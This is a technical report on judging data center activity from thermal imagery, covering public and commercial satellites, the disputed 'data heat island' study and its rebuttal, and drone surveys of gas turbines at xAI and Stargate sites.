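| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 2 | about 0.05 K in orbit | 10 a.m., nights on request | 8 days for the pair |
| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | 5 | 0.3 K or better | any hour | 1 to 5 days, irregular |
| SDGSAT-1 | 30 m | 3 | 0.2 K or better | mid-morning and mid-evening | about 11 days |
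| TRISHNA (design) | about 60 m | 4 | about 0.2 K | about 1 p.m. and 1 a.m. | 3 passes in 8 days |

In 2025, the French and Indian space agencies were aiming to launch their joint mission, TRISHNA, in 2026 or 2027. Its regular passes at 1 a.m. would provide the night images of every site that Landsat mostly lacks. The European Space Agency's LSTM, with 50 m pixels, and SBG-TIR, an American and Italian mission with 60 m pixels, were due to follow toward the end of the decade. SBG-TIR matters most for turbines because its design includes mid-wave bands. At 4 micrometers, the 2 m stack would raise a 60 m pixel by about 23 K on a mild night. Landsat Next, the successor to Landsat 9, is further off, and the White House called for a cheaper redesign in its budget request for 2026.

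### From radiation to surface temperature

A thermal band gives a brightness temperature, and most studies convert this to an estimate of the ground's true temperature, called the land surface temperature. The conversion needs the surface's emissivity. *Dynamics of Urban Heat Island in Lafia, Nasarawa State of Nigeria* (2025) follows a common route for Landsat. It calculates the brightness temperature, estimates from the optical bands how much of each pixel has plant cover, and uses that in working out the surface temperature. The usual formula for the last step is:

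Surface temperature = T ÷ [1 + (λT ÷ 14,388) × ln ε]

Here T is the brightness temperature in kelvins, λ is the wavelength in micrometers and ε is the emissivity. For a brightness temperature of 300 K at 10.9 micrometers, an emissivity of 0.97 gives a surface temperature of 302.1 K. An emissivity of 0.90 gives 307.4 K. If a roof's emissivity is really 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.97, the roof comes out about 5 K too cold. (The formula ignores the sky's radiation reflecting off the roof, which would make the error somewhat smaller.)

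The method suits fields and woods, where plant cover is a good guide to emissivity. A steel roof and a plowed field both have no plants, so the formula treats them alike. USGS publishes its own Landsat surface temperatures, properly corrected for the atmosphere, but it takes emissivity from a map based on images from 2000 to 2008 and adjusts it for vegetation. Many AI data center sites were farmland then. ECOSTRESS has an advantage because its standard method estimates emissivity and temperature together from several bands in the same pass.

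### Warm roofs by day

The 2025 Landsat analysis of the QTS data center in Atlanta shows the problem with daytime images. Landsat normally takes images after the sun has been on the roofs for hours, and the sun heats a roof far more than the servers under it do.

If the hall is 20 °C warmer than the outside air and the roof's insulation lets through 0.3 watts per square meter for each degree of difference, about 6 watts per square meter leak out. In strong sunlight, a dark roof may absorb 800 watts per square meter and a white one 300. That 500-watt difference is more than 80 times the leak, so an empty warehouse with a dark roof will look hotter than a busy data center with a white one.

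At night the leak might warm the roof by half a degree, which is still too little to be useful. Coolers are better evidence because they carry nearly all the computing heat. If the coolers are on the roof, a warm roof at 3 a.m. may well mean that the machines are on.

### Before and after start-up

The obvious way around the differences between surfaces is to compare a site with itself before and after it starts operating. But other things change too. One year is hotter than the next, and suburbs spread. Researchers therefore add a control site, a place that resembles the data center but did not start up, and subtract its change:

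Effect = (site after − site before) − (control after − control before)

If the site's night temperature rises from 291.0 to 294.0 K and the control's from 290.0 to 290.5 K, the effect is 2.5 K. A field makes a poor control because the result would include the effect of the new roof and parking lot. A warehouse of similar size, color and age is much better. The "before" images should also show the finished buildings, so that the result excludes the effect of construction.

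Suppose cloud leaves 20 usable images before start-up and 20 after, and the temperature difference between site and control varies by 1 K from one image to the next. Each 20-image average then has an uncertainty of about 0.22 K, and the change between the two averages has an uncertainty of 0.32 K, so an effect would have to exceed roughly 0.6 K to be detectable. One stack in a Landsat pixel would be too weak to detect, at 0.35 K. Six stacks sharing a pixel would be detectable, at about 2.1 K, as would the coolers in the earlier example, at about 3 K.

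That calculation assumes night images, which someone must request in advance for Landsat. It also assumes a known start date, but operators usually fill a data center with servers over months. A temperature rise that follows the growing load would be more convincing than a single jump. A useful check is to repeat the analysis with a start date one year before the real one. If the method still finds warming, something other than the servers is causing it.

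### Do data centers warm the land for kilometers around?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026) reported that the land surface warms by an average of 2.07 °C after a data center begins operating, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The warming was still 1 °C at 4.5 km from the sites, fell to 30% of its peak within 7 km, and could be measured out to 10 km. About 343 million people live within 10 km of the sites. The researchers compared the effect to the urban heat island, the tendency of cities to be warmer than the countryside.

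News outlets covered the result widely. US groups that oppose data centers added local warming to the harms they want developers to address, according to *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026), an analysis for the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data center operators. During a heatwave in June 2026, residents of Slough, a data center hub west of London, blamed the data centers for hot spots above 36 °C.

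The temperatures came from MODIS, the NASA instrument that Peterson and Wang used for fires. Its thermal pixels are 1 km wide, and the study used a reconstructed version of the data on a 500 m grid, covering 2004 to 2024. The team started with more than 11,000 data center locations, kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, and had 6,733 data points left after removing outliers and problematic records. For each site, they averaged the temperatures by month, removed the seasonal cycle, and calculated:

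Increase = temperature in a given month − average of the previous k months

The main results use k = 60 months, or five years. The study has no control sites and does not report day and night results separately. It relies on leaving out dense urban areas to exclude other causes of warming, but data centers outside cities often go up alongside new roads, warehouses and housing.

One problem is that a data center fills little of a pixel. A 2-hectare building covers 8% of a 500 m pixel. To raise the pixel's average temperature by 2 °C, the building would have to be 25 °C warmer than the land it replaced, averaged over days and nights. Raising it by 9 °C would take a difference of more than 110 °C. If roads and parking lots bring the developed area to 5 hectares, the required differences fall to 10 °C and 45 °C. A dark site could plausibly be 10 °C warmer than a field on a sunny day, but it could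 not be 45 °C warmer all month.

Warming at a distance is even harder to explain, because it would take far more heat than most of the sites release. Ground near 27 °C emits about 6 more watts per square meter for each degree it warms. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers 64 square kilometers, so keeping all of it 1 °C warmer takes roughly 390 MW. Warmer air overhead would return some of that radiation, but wind would also carry heat away. Judge notes that most of the sites are facilities of around 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom, although Marinoni and colleagues call them "AI hyperscalers," a term for the largest operators' data centers. These facilities release between a fortieth and a twentieth of the heat required, and they release it into the air instead of the ground.

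The study's regional examples have the same problem on a larger scale. Marinoni and colleagues suggest that data centers might explain unusual warming of about 2 °C in Aragon, a Spanish region of nearly 48,000 square kilometers. By the same arithmetic, that warming would take almost 600 GW, several times the power that all the world's data centers use.

The timing in the study's own figures also makes it hard to attribute the warming to either the servers or the buildings. The average increase is 2.03 °C compared with the previous 12 months and 2.12 °C compared with the previous ten years. Gradual regional warming would have made the second figure much larger, so a slow climate trend is not the main cause. The warming appears suddenly, around the month a site opens.

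Judge points out that servers do not heat up a site suddenly, because operators switch them on in stages. Judge's explanation is that concrete roofs and parking lots could produce the whole increase without any waste heat. But builders clear the land and put up the roof months before a site opens, so a 12-month comparison period would already include much of that change. The increase should then be clearly smaller than with a ten-year period, but it is almost the same. One site's roofs and parking lots also cannot warm 64 square kilometers.

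The map of warming by distance has a related weakness. Its formula compares the month when operations start with earlier months, so the reported 10 km reach describes warming at a time when most sites would have been running at a fraction of their eventual load.

The lowest reported increase, 0.3 °C, is also odd. Weather alone can make a month at one location a degree or two colder than normal. Among thousands of sites, some should have opened in cold months and shown a decrease, even if data centers did add 2 °C on average. The removal of outliers may explain why none did, but the paper does not give its rule for removing them. A sudden jump at every site looks more like an effect of the data processing than of anything on the ground, though the published description is too short to identify the step responsible.

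Critics had focused on sunlight. The writer Andy Masley called the paper the worst research on AI and the environment he had read. According to Futurism's *Hot Commodity*, his main objection was that sun on the buildings could produce the apparent warming in satellite data. Futurism also notes that Masley relied partly on an AI model's reading of the paper.

In a study published in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026, Jiawei Jing and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. According to *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026), a summary from the journal's publisher, they used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare 12 data centers near Tokyo, which opened between 2011 and 2025, with control sites. They analyzed day and night separately.

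Daytime ground temperature at the sites fell by 1.8 to 2.2 °C after the data centers opened. The researchers attribute the drop to modern roofs, which reflect more sunlight than the crops and open fields they replace. At night, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and clusters several kilometers wide warmed by less than 0.3 °C. The team calculated that warming on the scale Marinoni and colleagues reported would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release. The rough estimate above, 20 to 40 times, falls within that range.

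On-site power would not eliminate the shortfall. A site that generates its electricity in simple-cycle turbines at 35% efficiency releases almost three times as much heat as one that draws the same electricity from the grid, but the shortfall would still be a factor of 2 to 15.

In dry and continental climates, Jing and colleagues found that night warming began during construction, before any servers were running, and that it matched the warming at ordinary developments such as warehouses. This comparison is the most useful test because it can separate the effect of the buildings from that of computing, but Marinoni and colleagues did not make it.

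Jing's design is limited too, because twelve sites in one humid coastal region are a small sample, even with the tests in other climates. Errors in emissivity may also account for part of the measured daytime cooling. Near 300 K, an emissivity error of 0.01 shifts the measured surface temperature by about half a degree, so replacing crops with metal could make a site appear 1 or 2 °C cooler with no change in its real temperature. The same error at night could hide slight warming from the coolers, but not several degrees of warming over farmland kilometers away, where the surface is unchanged.

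Both lead authors have business ties. Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, and Marinoni's affiliations include a company called Glitch Analytics as well as the University of Cambridge. Marinoni and colleagues did not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026.

Jing's evidence is stronger. The control sites, separate night results and energy calculation all support the same conclusion, and the larger study has nothing comparable. A broad warm area in MODIS data is not a useful sign of undeclared computing, and a new data center may even look cooler by day than the field it replaced.

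None of this rules out warmer air close to the coolers. Satellites measure surface temperature, but people feel air temperature, which can behave quite differently. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) argues against using one for the other. Harper reports that Jing and colleagues accept that the air could warm by less than 1 °C within a few hundred meters of concentrated vents in dry climates. In CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?*, researchers say Slough's residents probably do feel heat from the data centers. Judge adds that the effect will grow as sites get larger and more of them burn gas.

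Ground measurements can settle that question better than satellites can. Researchers at Arizona State University have measured heat downwind of data centers and plan to cover more hours and weather conditions, then model the air around the sites, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026).

### Turbines, engines and gas flares

Public satellites already detect one kind of hot gas equipment, the gas flare, every night. Oil companies use these open flames to burn off unwanted gas, and VIIRS Nightfire, a system from the Colorado School of Mines, maps them worldwide. It uses data from VIIRS, an instrument on American weather satellites that pass at about 1:30 a.m. Nightfire detects flares as bright spots in the short-wave infrared, near 1.6 micrometers, where the ground is almost completely dark at night. It then fits Planck's law to several bands to estimate each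 flame's temperature and size.

A turbine stack is much harder to detect with Nightfire than a flare because it is cooler. A flare burns at around 1,750 K, while the stack is at 770 K, which makes the flare about 700 times as bright per unit area at 1.6 micrometers. At that wavelength, a flame of only a quarter of a square meter would be more than 50 times as bright as a stack opening 2 m across. Nightfire's pixels are also 750 m wide, so even at 4 micrometers, where the stack is easier to detect, it would raise a pixel's measured temperature by only 0.2 K.

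VIIRS might still detect a plant with many turbines. It has a second set of bands with 375 m pixels, which NASA uses to map fires. Thirty open stacks of the same size within one of those pixels would raise its brightness temperature at 4 micrometers by nearly 20 K on a mild night, about as much as a small fire. An analyst could tell from this that something hot was there, but not whether it was a steel furnace or turbines, or how many turbines there were.

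Landsat may be more likely to detect the stack in its short-wave infrared bands than in its thermal bands. The short-wave bands have true 30 m pixels and are included in Landsat's night images. In a band near 2.2 micrometers, the 2 m stack would add about 1.65 to the pixel's radiance, in the units used earlier. By day, ground that reflects a fifth of the sunlight has a radiance of about 4, and ordinary differences between surfaces could hide the stack. At night, the ground emits less than 0.001, and the stack's signal would be nearly 100 times the band's specified noise limit of about 0.017. Landsat also looks almost straight down, which gives it a good view into a vertical stack.

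Engines would be close to the limit of detection. A pipe half a meter wide at 418 °C would add about 0.04, a little over twice the permitted noise. A combined-cycle plant would hardly show, because its stack gas is too cool to emit much at 2.2 micrometers. A fixed cap over a turbine stack could also remove most of the signal. Researchers already use Landsat's short-wave infrared night images to study volcanoes and flares, but no one appears to have published an attempt to detect a data center's turbines this way. SpaceXAI's plant in Southaven would be a good place for a first test because its turbines are already well known.

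## What do commercial thermal satellites add?

The sharpest thermal satellite images now on sale have pixels 3.5 m wide, small enough to trace heat to a single exhaust stack or row of coolers. They come from HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026. Most of the public evidence about what HotSat-2 and its predecessor can show also comes from SatVu. The best of that evidence concerns a gas-export plant with the same kinds of turbines and coolers as a data center that generates its own power.

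### The HotSat satellites

SatVu's HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to the European Space Agency's *HotSat-1 Overview*. The company then had no working satellite for more than two years, until HotSat-2 reached orbit on March 30, 2026 (SatVu, 2026). HotSat-2 began commercial service on June 29, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). HotSat-3 is behind schedule. SatVu planned to launch it in mid-2026, according to an April company presentation (McMillan, *SatVu Update*, 2026). By the end of June, the company was promising a launch later in the year, and no news of one had appeared by early December.

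The camera works in the mid-wave infrared, where hot stacks stand out most. ESA's *About HotSat-1* lists pixels 3.5 m wide when the first satellite looked straight down and 6.8 m wide at a slant of 45 degrees, with a sensitivity of 2 K or better. HotSat-1 passed over a site at roughly 12:40 a.m. and 12:40 p.m. The sensor recorded wavelengths from 3.7 to 5 micrometers at night, and during the day a filter blocked wavelengths below 4.5 micrometers to reduce reflected sunlight.

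If the ground reflects a tenth of the midday sun, the reflected light adds about 36% to the ground's own emission at 4 micrometers, but only about 6% at 4.75. The filter removes little of a stack's signal. At 4.75 micrometers, a surface at 770 K is still nearly 500 times as bright as ground at 300 K.

Turbine exhaust is hot enough to stand out from sensor noise. On a mild night, an opening only 5 cm wide at exhaust temperature would raise the reading of a 3.5 m pixel by 6 K at 4 micrometers, three times a noise level of 2 K. The half-meter exhaust pipe of a gas engine, which Landsat could barely detect, would raise it by nearly 90 K. Coolers also show up more clearly, because a bank of them fills whole HotSat pixels. Coolers 15 K warmer than their surroundings appear almost 15 K warmer, compared with about 3 K in the earlier 100 m example.

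HotSat has a single thermal band, however, so Dozier's two-band method will not work on its images. A pixel 30 K warmer than the ground could show a large, uniformly warm surface or a 14 cm hole at 770 K. An analyst has to tell which from the shape of the warm area and an optical image of the same spot. The thermal image shows little detail of shape, since GE Vernova's LM2500XPRESS turbine unit would be about eight HotSat pixels long and less than one wide.

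### Relative values and temperatures

SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* describes a product in which colors show how warm each surface is relative to the coldest pixel in the same image. That pixel is set to zero, warmer pixels get higher numbers, and the color scale runs from dark blue to orange. If the coldest thing in one image is a pond at 5 °C and in the next is a metal roof that reads −10 °C, every other surface gets a higher number in the second image even if its temperature has not changed. Such an image can show that one stack is hotter than the stack beside it, but not that it is hotter than it was last month.

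A buyer needs calibrated temperatures for that. UP42's *SatVu*, a product page from a company that resells satellite images, lists a bundle containing a raw image and a file of surface brightness temperatures. Under a draft standard from CEOS, a committee of the world's space agencies, these temperatures are corrected for the atmosphere but not for emissivity, so bare metal still appears colder than it is.

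The calibration has errors of several degrees. McMillan (2026), in *HotSat Uncertainty Budget*, worked through the sources of error in HotSat-1 images:

| Source of error | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Uneven response across the detector | 2 K |
| Infrared radiation from the telescope itself | about 2 K |
| Radiation lost inside the telescope | 2.5 K |
| Detector gain | 0.4 K |
| Signal present without any light | 0.3 K |

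If these errors are independent, they combine to nearly 4 K. The error budget does not yet include the atmospheric correction. As of April, SatVu did not supply these estimates to customers, but it planned to produce them for every HotSat-2 image.

An error of 4 K hardly matters for a stack pixel that appears 300 K hotter than the ground. For coolers 15 K warmer than their surroundings, it is about a quarter of the signal and could hide a drop from full to three-quarters load. Most of the errors make the whole image too warm or too cool, so they largely cancel when an analyst compares a cooler with the road next to it. They may not cancel between two dates, so a careful comparison would measure the cooler against the same road both times.

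SatVu also offers a "stacked" image, which combines several frames from one pass. If the noise is random, averaging 16 frames reduces it from 2 K to 0.5 K. Stacking does not reduce errors that are the same in every frame.

UP42 lists a positional accuracy of 15 m, or more than four pixels, for the temperature file, which means that nine in ten points should fall within that distance of their true location. The raw file can be off by 200 m. Turbine units often stand less than 15 m apart, so an analyst must align the thermal image with a sharp optical one before assigning heat to a particular machine.

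### Golden Pass: turbines and coolers starting up

The Golden Pass plant on the Texas coast chills natural gas into a liquid that ships can carry. In each of its production lines, called trains, gas turbines drive the compressors of a large refrigeration system, which releases its heat through long banks of finned tubes with fans. Engineers call these turbines "mechanical-drive" because they turn compressors rather than generators, but their exhaust stacks are much like those of turbines that generate power. The finned coolers work like the dry coolers at a data center.

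SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) compares HotSat-2 images from May 3 and July 9. The May image showed no discernible heat from Train 1. In July, heat appeared at the turbines' exhaust stacks and along the whole length of the cooler banks. Analysts at AllSource Analysis, SatVu's partner, matched these heat sources to the plant's layout and concluded that Train 1 was producing liquefied gas. The images also showed flares and "limited but clearly discernible" heat from the terminal's own power plant, where different turbines were running on the two dates.

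New surfaces, the main confounder in the Landsat studies, probably do not explain the change here, because Train 1 had the same steel and concrete in both images. The cooler banks and the turbine stacks warmed together, as expected if the turbines were driving the refrigeration. A sunnier day might have warmed the cooler banks, but it would not have created hot spots at the stacks.

The inference that running machines mean production is weaker. Operators also run compressors while testing a new train, before any liquefied gas reaches a tank, and the heat could look the same. AllSource used other data too, but the announcement does not name it or give temperatures, the hour of either satellite pass, or a record from the operator. The plant's operating log for July 9 would make the case much stronger.

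The power plant is the closest match to a data center's turbines, but SatVu has published the least about it. "Limited" heat might mean that few turbines were on, or that the plant recovers heat from its exhaust. The turbines that drive gas compressors are often several times the size of the mobile units at data centers, and their wider stacks are easier to see, although by the calculation above even a narrow stack should be visible.

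### Rockdale and Abilene

SatVu has published one analysis of a computing site, a grid-powered bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) reports distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and infers which parts of the mine were active or dormant. The inference is plausible because the largest transformers run warm under load and would fill at least one pixel.

But no one outside the company can easily check it. SatVu did not name the mine. Pultarova (2025), in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, says it is probably Riot Platforms' 700 MW site. SatVu advertised the image as showing "near-real-time activity", but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from HotSat-1, so it was at least two years old when SatVu released it. The announcement does not date the image. With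 a date, an analyst could at least compare the image with the monthly mining figures Riot published in 2023.

SatVu was already marketing the idea to investors in January 2026. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises signs of a data center's start-up "days or weeks before public announcements", but the only example is the Rockdale image, a single view of a mine that had been running for years.

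The HotSat-2 image of Abilene has even less with it. UP42 uses it to illustrate its product page, with a caption that identifies a data center in Abilene and no date or analysis. If this is the Stargate campus, it could make a good test. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimated the campus's IT power at 421 MW. Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs, but Epoch AI had not confirmed that they were operating. A night image from that spring should therefore have shown warm coolers beside the first four buildings and perhaps none beside the others. Epoch AI's record is itself an estimate, so even a match would fall short of a meter reading. (Drones have also taken thermal images of Abilene, from much closer.)

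### Refineries in Cuba and India

SatVu introduced HotSat-2 in May with images of energy plants in three countries. In Cuba, the satellite recorded heat at the Hermanos Díaz refinery on April 25, 2026. Two days later the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude oil, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). This is the only case for which SatVu cites a dated outside event, and the date of the announcement is consistent with the heat recorded.

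But SatVu released the image on May 7, ten days after the announcement, so it was not a prediction. The company did not provide an earlier image of the refinery when it was cold. A thermal image also can't show whether crude is domestic or imported, so that information came from the government.

SatVu's caption for its image of the Jamnagar refinery in India, the largest in the world, says the plant was not running at full capacity. SpaceNews' *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* connects this with the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A shortage of crude would make reduced output likely but does not confirm it. SatVu cites no production figures and shows no image of Jamnagar at full output for comparison. The complex covers around 30 square kilometers, nearly twice the area of a HotSat scene, so one scene cannot show all of it.

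The third plant, Gorgon in Australia, liquefies gas, as Golden Pass does. SatVu put it at "50% operational capacity" but did not explain the figure. Gorgon has three liquefaction trains, so 50% does not match a whole number of them. The figure might be based on stacks, coolers or total brightness, and each would need its own conversion to output.

SatVu chose which of these cases to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how often its analysts call an idle plant active or miss one that is running. An independent group could measure this by buying images of power plants that report their output every hour and interpreting the images before looking at the reports. Researchers can apply to ESA for access to the HotSat-1 archive, which would be enough for a first attempt, although its images predate nearly all the gas plants at data centers.

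### Clouds, roofs and the cost of looking

Cloud blocks HotSat's view, as it does for any thermal camera, although SatVu's January sales page advertises oversight that works "24/7, regardless of weather". SatVu checks every image for cloud, and UP42 supplies a cloud mask with each one. Customers who order through UP42 can limit cloud cover on standard orders, but to no lower than 25%. They can't set a limit on high-priority orders, so they may pay for an image obscured by cloud.

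Smoke may be one source of the confusion. When HotSat-2 launched, SatVu's chief executive said that the satellite could image a refinery through the smoke of an explosion and show which units were damaged. That is reasonable for thin smoke, because most smoke particles are much smaller than the wavelengths the sensor records. Clouds can block the view because their droplets are larger than those wavelengths, and dense smoke from burning oil can block it too.

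Other coverage claims that the satellite can see into buildings. Clark (2026), in *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*, writes that HotSat-2 can detect movement inside them, then adds that it does not see through walls like an X-ray camera. Only the second statement is right. A roof is opaque to thermal infrared, so the sensor measures only the roof's outer surface. Even if all of the roughly 100 watts a person gives off passed straight up through one 3.5 m pixel of roof, the surface would warm by about a degree at most, too little to detect at the sensor's stated sensitivity. The warming would also be far too slow to reveal movement. SatVu's vice president for business development told Payload that thermal images show what is happening "underneath the structure", but at a data center they show only the equipment outside, and the analyst has to infer what is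 happening inside.

UP42's prices start at 113,700 credits for a new scene and 56,900 for one from the archive. At UP42's usual rate of 100 credits to the euro, a new scene costs about €1,100. Weekly images of one site for a year would cost nearly €60,000, while Landsat images are free.

Someone also has to choose the target, because each scene covers only 3.5 by 4.5 km. HotSat-1 could take 200 scenes a day, covering about 3,200 square kilometers. At that rate, covering all of Texas once would take seven months, even with no cloud and no other customers.

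One satellite can image most sites about once a day if the buyer accepts a sharply slanted view, or every two days if the viewing angle is limited to 30 degrees. Its orbit brings it over a site at the same local times, so a turbine that runs only during the early-evening peak in demand would look idle in every image taken shortly after midnight. SatVu hopes to reach 20 observations a day with ten or more satellites, but that depends on funding for satellites it has not yet built.

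### Other operators

SatVu's competitors mostly use the long-wave band, with larger pixels and much wider coverage. Many of their customers want to measure crops, water or city heat.

| Satellites | Thermal band | Pixel size | Revisit | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatVu HotSat-2 | mid-wave | 3.5 m | about 1 day | on sale since June 2026 |
| constellr SkyBee-1 and -2 | long-wave | 28.9 m | 3 days at best, by day | operating |
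| Hydrosat VanZyl-1 and -2 | long-wave | tens of meters | not stated | operating |
| Hydrosat Osiris | long-wave | 25 m | daily (planned) | first two due in 2027 |
| SuperSharp | long-wave | 3 m (planned) | not stated | launch due in late 2026, unconfirmed |
| Albedo Clarity-1 | long-wave | 2 m (design) | not stated | launched in 2025, current status uncertain |

constellr, a German company, has the most precise sensor of the group on paper. constellr's *Technical Specifications* claims a noise level of 0.03 K and an accuracy better than 2 K, and lists night images as available from 2026. The company keeps its readings steady by comparing them with those of weather satellites that watch the same region all day, as constellr's *LST precision cal val procedure* explains. A 2 m stack at 770 K would raise one of its pixels by about 4 K on a mild night, against 0.35 K for Landsat. On even ground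 that might stand out, but several turbines would share the pixel, and so might the coolers. A third satellite is due in early 2027, according to constellr's *Capability Statement* (2026).

Hydrosat (2026) reports that its two VanZyl satellites record more than 10 million square kilometers a day, about 3,000 times as much as HotSat-1 could. Its planned Osiris satellites would image strips up to 340 km wide by day and night. The same stack would add 5 to 6 K to an Osiris pixel. An analyst could use images like these to notice a change in a region, then order a HotSat scene to see which machines had warmed up.

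The availability of the finest long-wave images is less certain. The American company Albedo designed Clarity-1 to take thermal images with 2 m pixels. SuperSharp, a spin-off from the University of Cambridge, is building a 3 m thermal camera, and GeoConnexion's *SuperSharp and NanoAvionics to partner* gives the camera's launch date as the second half of 2026. Such a satellite could supply the second band that HotSat lacks if it and HotSat imaged the site at nearly the same time. The Indian startup SatLeo Labs also plans thermal satellites to monitor city heat, crops and wildfires (Kuthunur, 2026, *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space*).

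HotSat may eventually have a rival in its own band. Hydrosat announced a mid-wave program, Nyktòs, in November (SatNews, *Hydrosat Unveils Nyktòs Tactical MWIR Program, Expands European Footprint for Sovereign ISR*, 2026). *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) describes it as high-resolution imaging for governments' own surveillance missions, so residents and researchers may never be able to buy the images.

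## Can a thermal image tell which turbines are running, and how hard?

From a few hundred meters away, a thermal camera can usually show which turbines are running. It is much worse at showing how hard they are running, because a turbine's exhaust can stay equally hot while its output halves. The evidence comes from an airplane flight over Memphis in 2025 and a series of drone flights since. A common drone camera has 12-micrometer detector elements and a 13.5 mm lens, so at 300 m each pixel covers about 27 cm. At that resolution, a stack opening 2 m wide is seven or eight pixels across, compared with less than one pixel in the sharpest thermal satellite images.

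### Memphis and Southaven

On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) photographed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 site from an airplane flown by the non-profit SouthWings. Days later the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that he had been in contact with xAI and that "there are only 15 that are on". He said the others were in storage at the site. SELC returned with a thermal camera on a flight that its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* lists under April 24. The new images showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat, according to The Guardian's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer* (2025). xAI, the mayor and the county health department did not respond to the newspaper.

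The photographer used a handheld thermal camera, according to an interview by Gillies in *Inside the reporting*. SELC's account doesn't give the camera's model or the airplane's height. The images contradict the mayor's statement only for the day of the flight, since xAI could have started more turbines after he spoke.

An optical gas imaging camera, which records a narrow infrared band where methane absorbs and emits, provided a partial check. The environmental group Oilfield Witness used one to film the site on May 13. Gas Outlook's *xAI data centre emits plumes of pollution, new video shows* describes large plumes, and a retired Texas regulator who reviewed the video agreed they were significant. Earlier that month, the local chamber of commerce had said the turbines were "being demobilized". The plumes are good evidence that exhaust was flowing, which a hot stack alone does not prove.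 They are weaker evidence of how much methane the exhaust contained, because hot water vapor can show up in the same band. Gas Outlook gives no count of active stacks to compare with the 33.

The best-documented survey is of xAI's plant in Southaven, Mississippi. In late January 2026, Evan Simon, a reporter for the non-profit newsroom Floodlight, flew a high-end thermal drone from the backyard of a resident across the street. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the plant's 27 turbines were running. It does not give the drone's height, but US rules normally limit such flights to 400 feet (122 m). From that height and from one side, one turbine can block the view of another, so the wording in Gillies' interview, "at least 15", is safer.

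Three experts examined the images, including Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulator confirmed that the site had 27 turbines, and other records showed that xAI had used 18 of them since November. xAI did not respond to Floodlight. The most useful check came from the regulator, which defended "the turbines currently operating" as mobile units that needed no permit. It thereby conceded that some were running, but did not say how many.

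The civil rights group NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, and on October 30 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The judge rejected the company's argument that the turbines are exempt as mobile sources.

The plant had grown to at least 57 turbines by July, according to The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, so the January count doesn't show how many are running there now.

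### One hot turbine in Abilene

In late 2025 SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring of energy projects, surveyed the Stargate campus in Abilene. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports ten gas-fired generating units, one of them with visible exhaust. The coolers of the first two computing buildings were warm throughout. Floodlight flew its own drone there for the PBS film *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See* and also found one of the ten turbines running. A photo caption in The Texas Tribune dates the drone image to late March 2026.

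The campus was taking most of its power from the grid. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that 0.3 GW was operating there in April, but an analyst who looked only at the turbines would have concluded that the campus was nearly idle. At a site with a grid connection, the coolers are a better guide to computing than the turbines, which show only where some of the power comes from.

The developer, Crusoe, says the turbines are for backup only, although its permits allow continuous use, according to Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026). Two visits each found a turbine running, which would be unlikely if the turbines ran only for backup and routine tests. If Crusoe tested each machine for an hour a month, one at a time, a turbine would be running about 1.4% of the time, or about 6% of working hours if it tested only then.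 Commissioning most likely explains the first sighting, since Cleanview says the turbines' construction ended in January 2026. The March sighting could be late commissioning, a long test or regular service, which would all look the same in a thermal image.

The warm coolers are strong evidence that the halls were drawing power. SynMax goes further and calls them "definitive evidence of live AI workloads", but builders often test a hall's cooling with banks of electric heaters before chips arrive, and these would warm the coolers in the same way. Such a test is unlikely here because Crusoe had announced the opening two months earlier.

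### Start dates in Texas and New Jersey

SynMax's customers mostly want to know whether a data center has started on schedule. The company charges $1,000 for a dedicated drone visit, about the price of one new HotSat scene. It gets reported dates from a database run by Industrial Information Resources (IIR), which tracks construction projects.

At a campus in Red Oak, Texas, the database listed one 52 MW building as under construction, with a start date of February 28, 2026. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* (2026) reports that thermal images showed it operating on January 21, five weeks ahead of schedule. Two neighboring buildings looked finished but were not yet operating. The heat could also have come from a heater test, and SynMax cites nothing from the operator that would rule that out.

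The evidence is firmer for Helios, a converted bitcoin mine in Afton, Texas. On June 17, Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* judged from an optical image that the first building looked complete, but did not count it as operational. SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026) found hot coolers there on July 31, four months before the IIR start date. The heat is consistent with an earlier statement by the owner, Galaxy Digital, that it had brought this phase online in early July.

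Vineland, New Jersey, is the hardest case. Nebius owns the chips there and rents computing to Microsoft. The site has a yard of 62 gas-fueled generators about 500 m from the halls. IIR listed the first 50 MW hall as operational from October 31, 2025.

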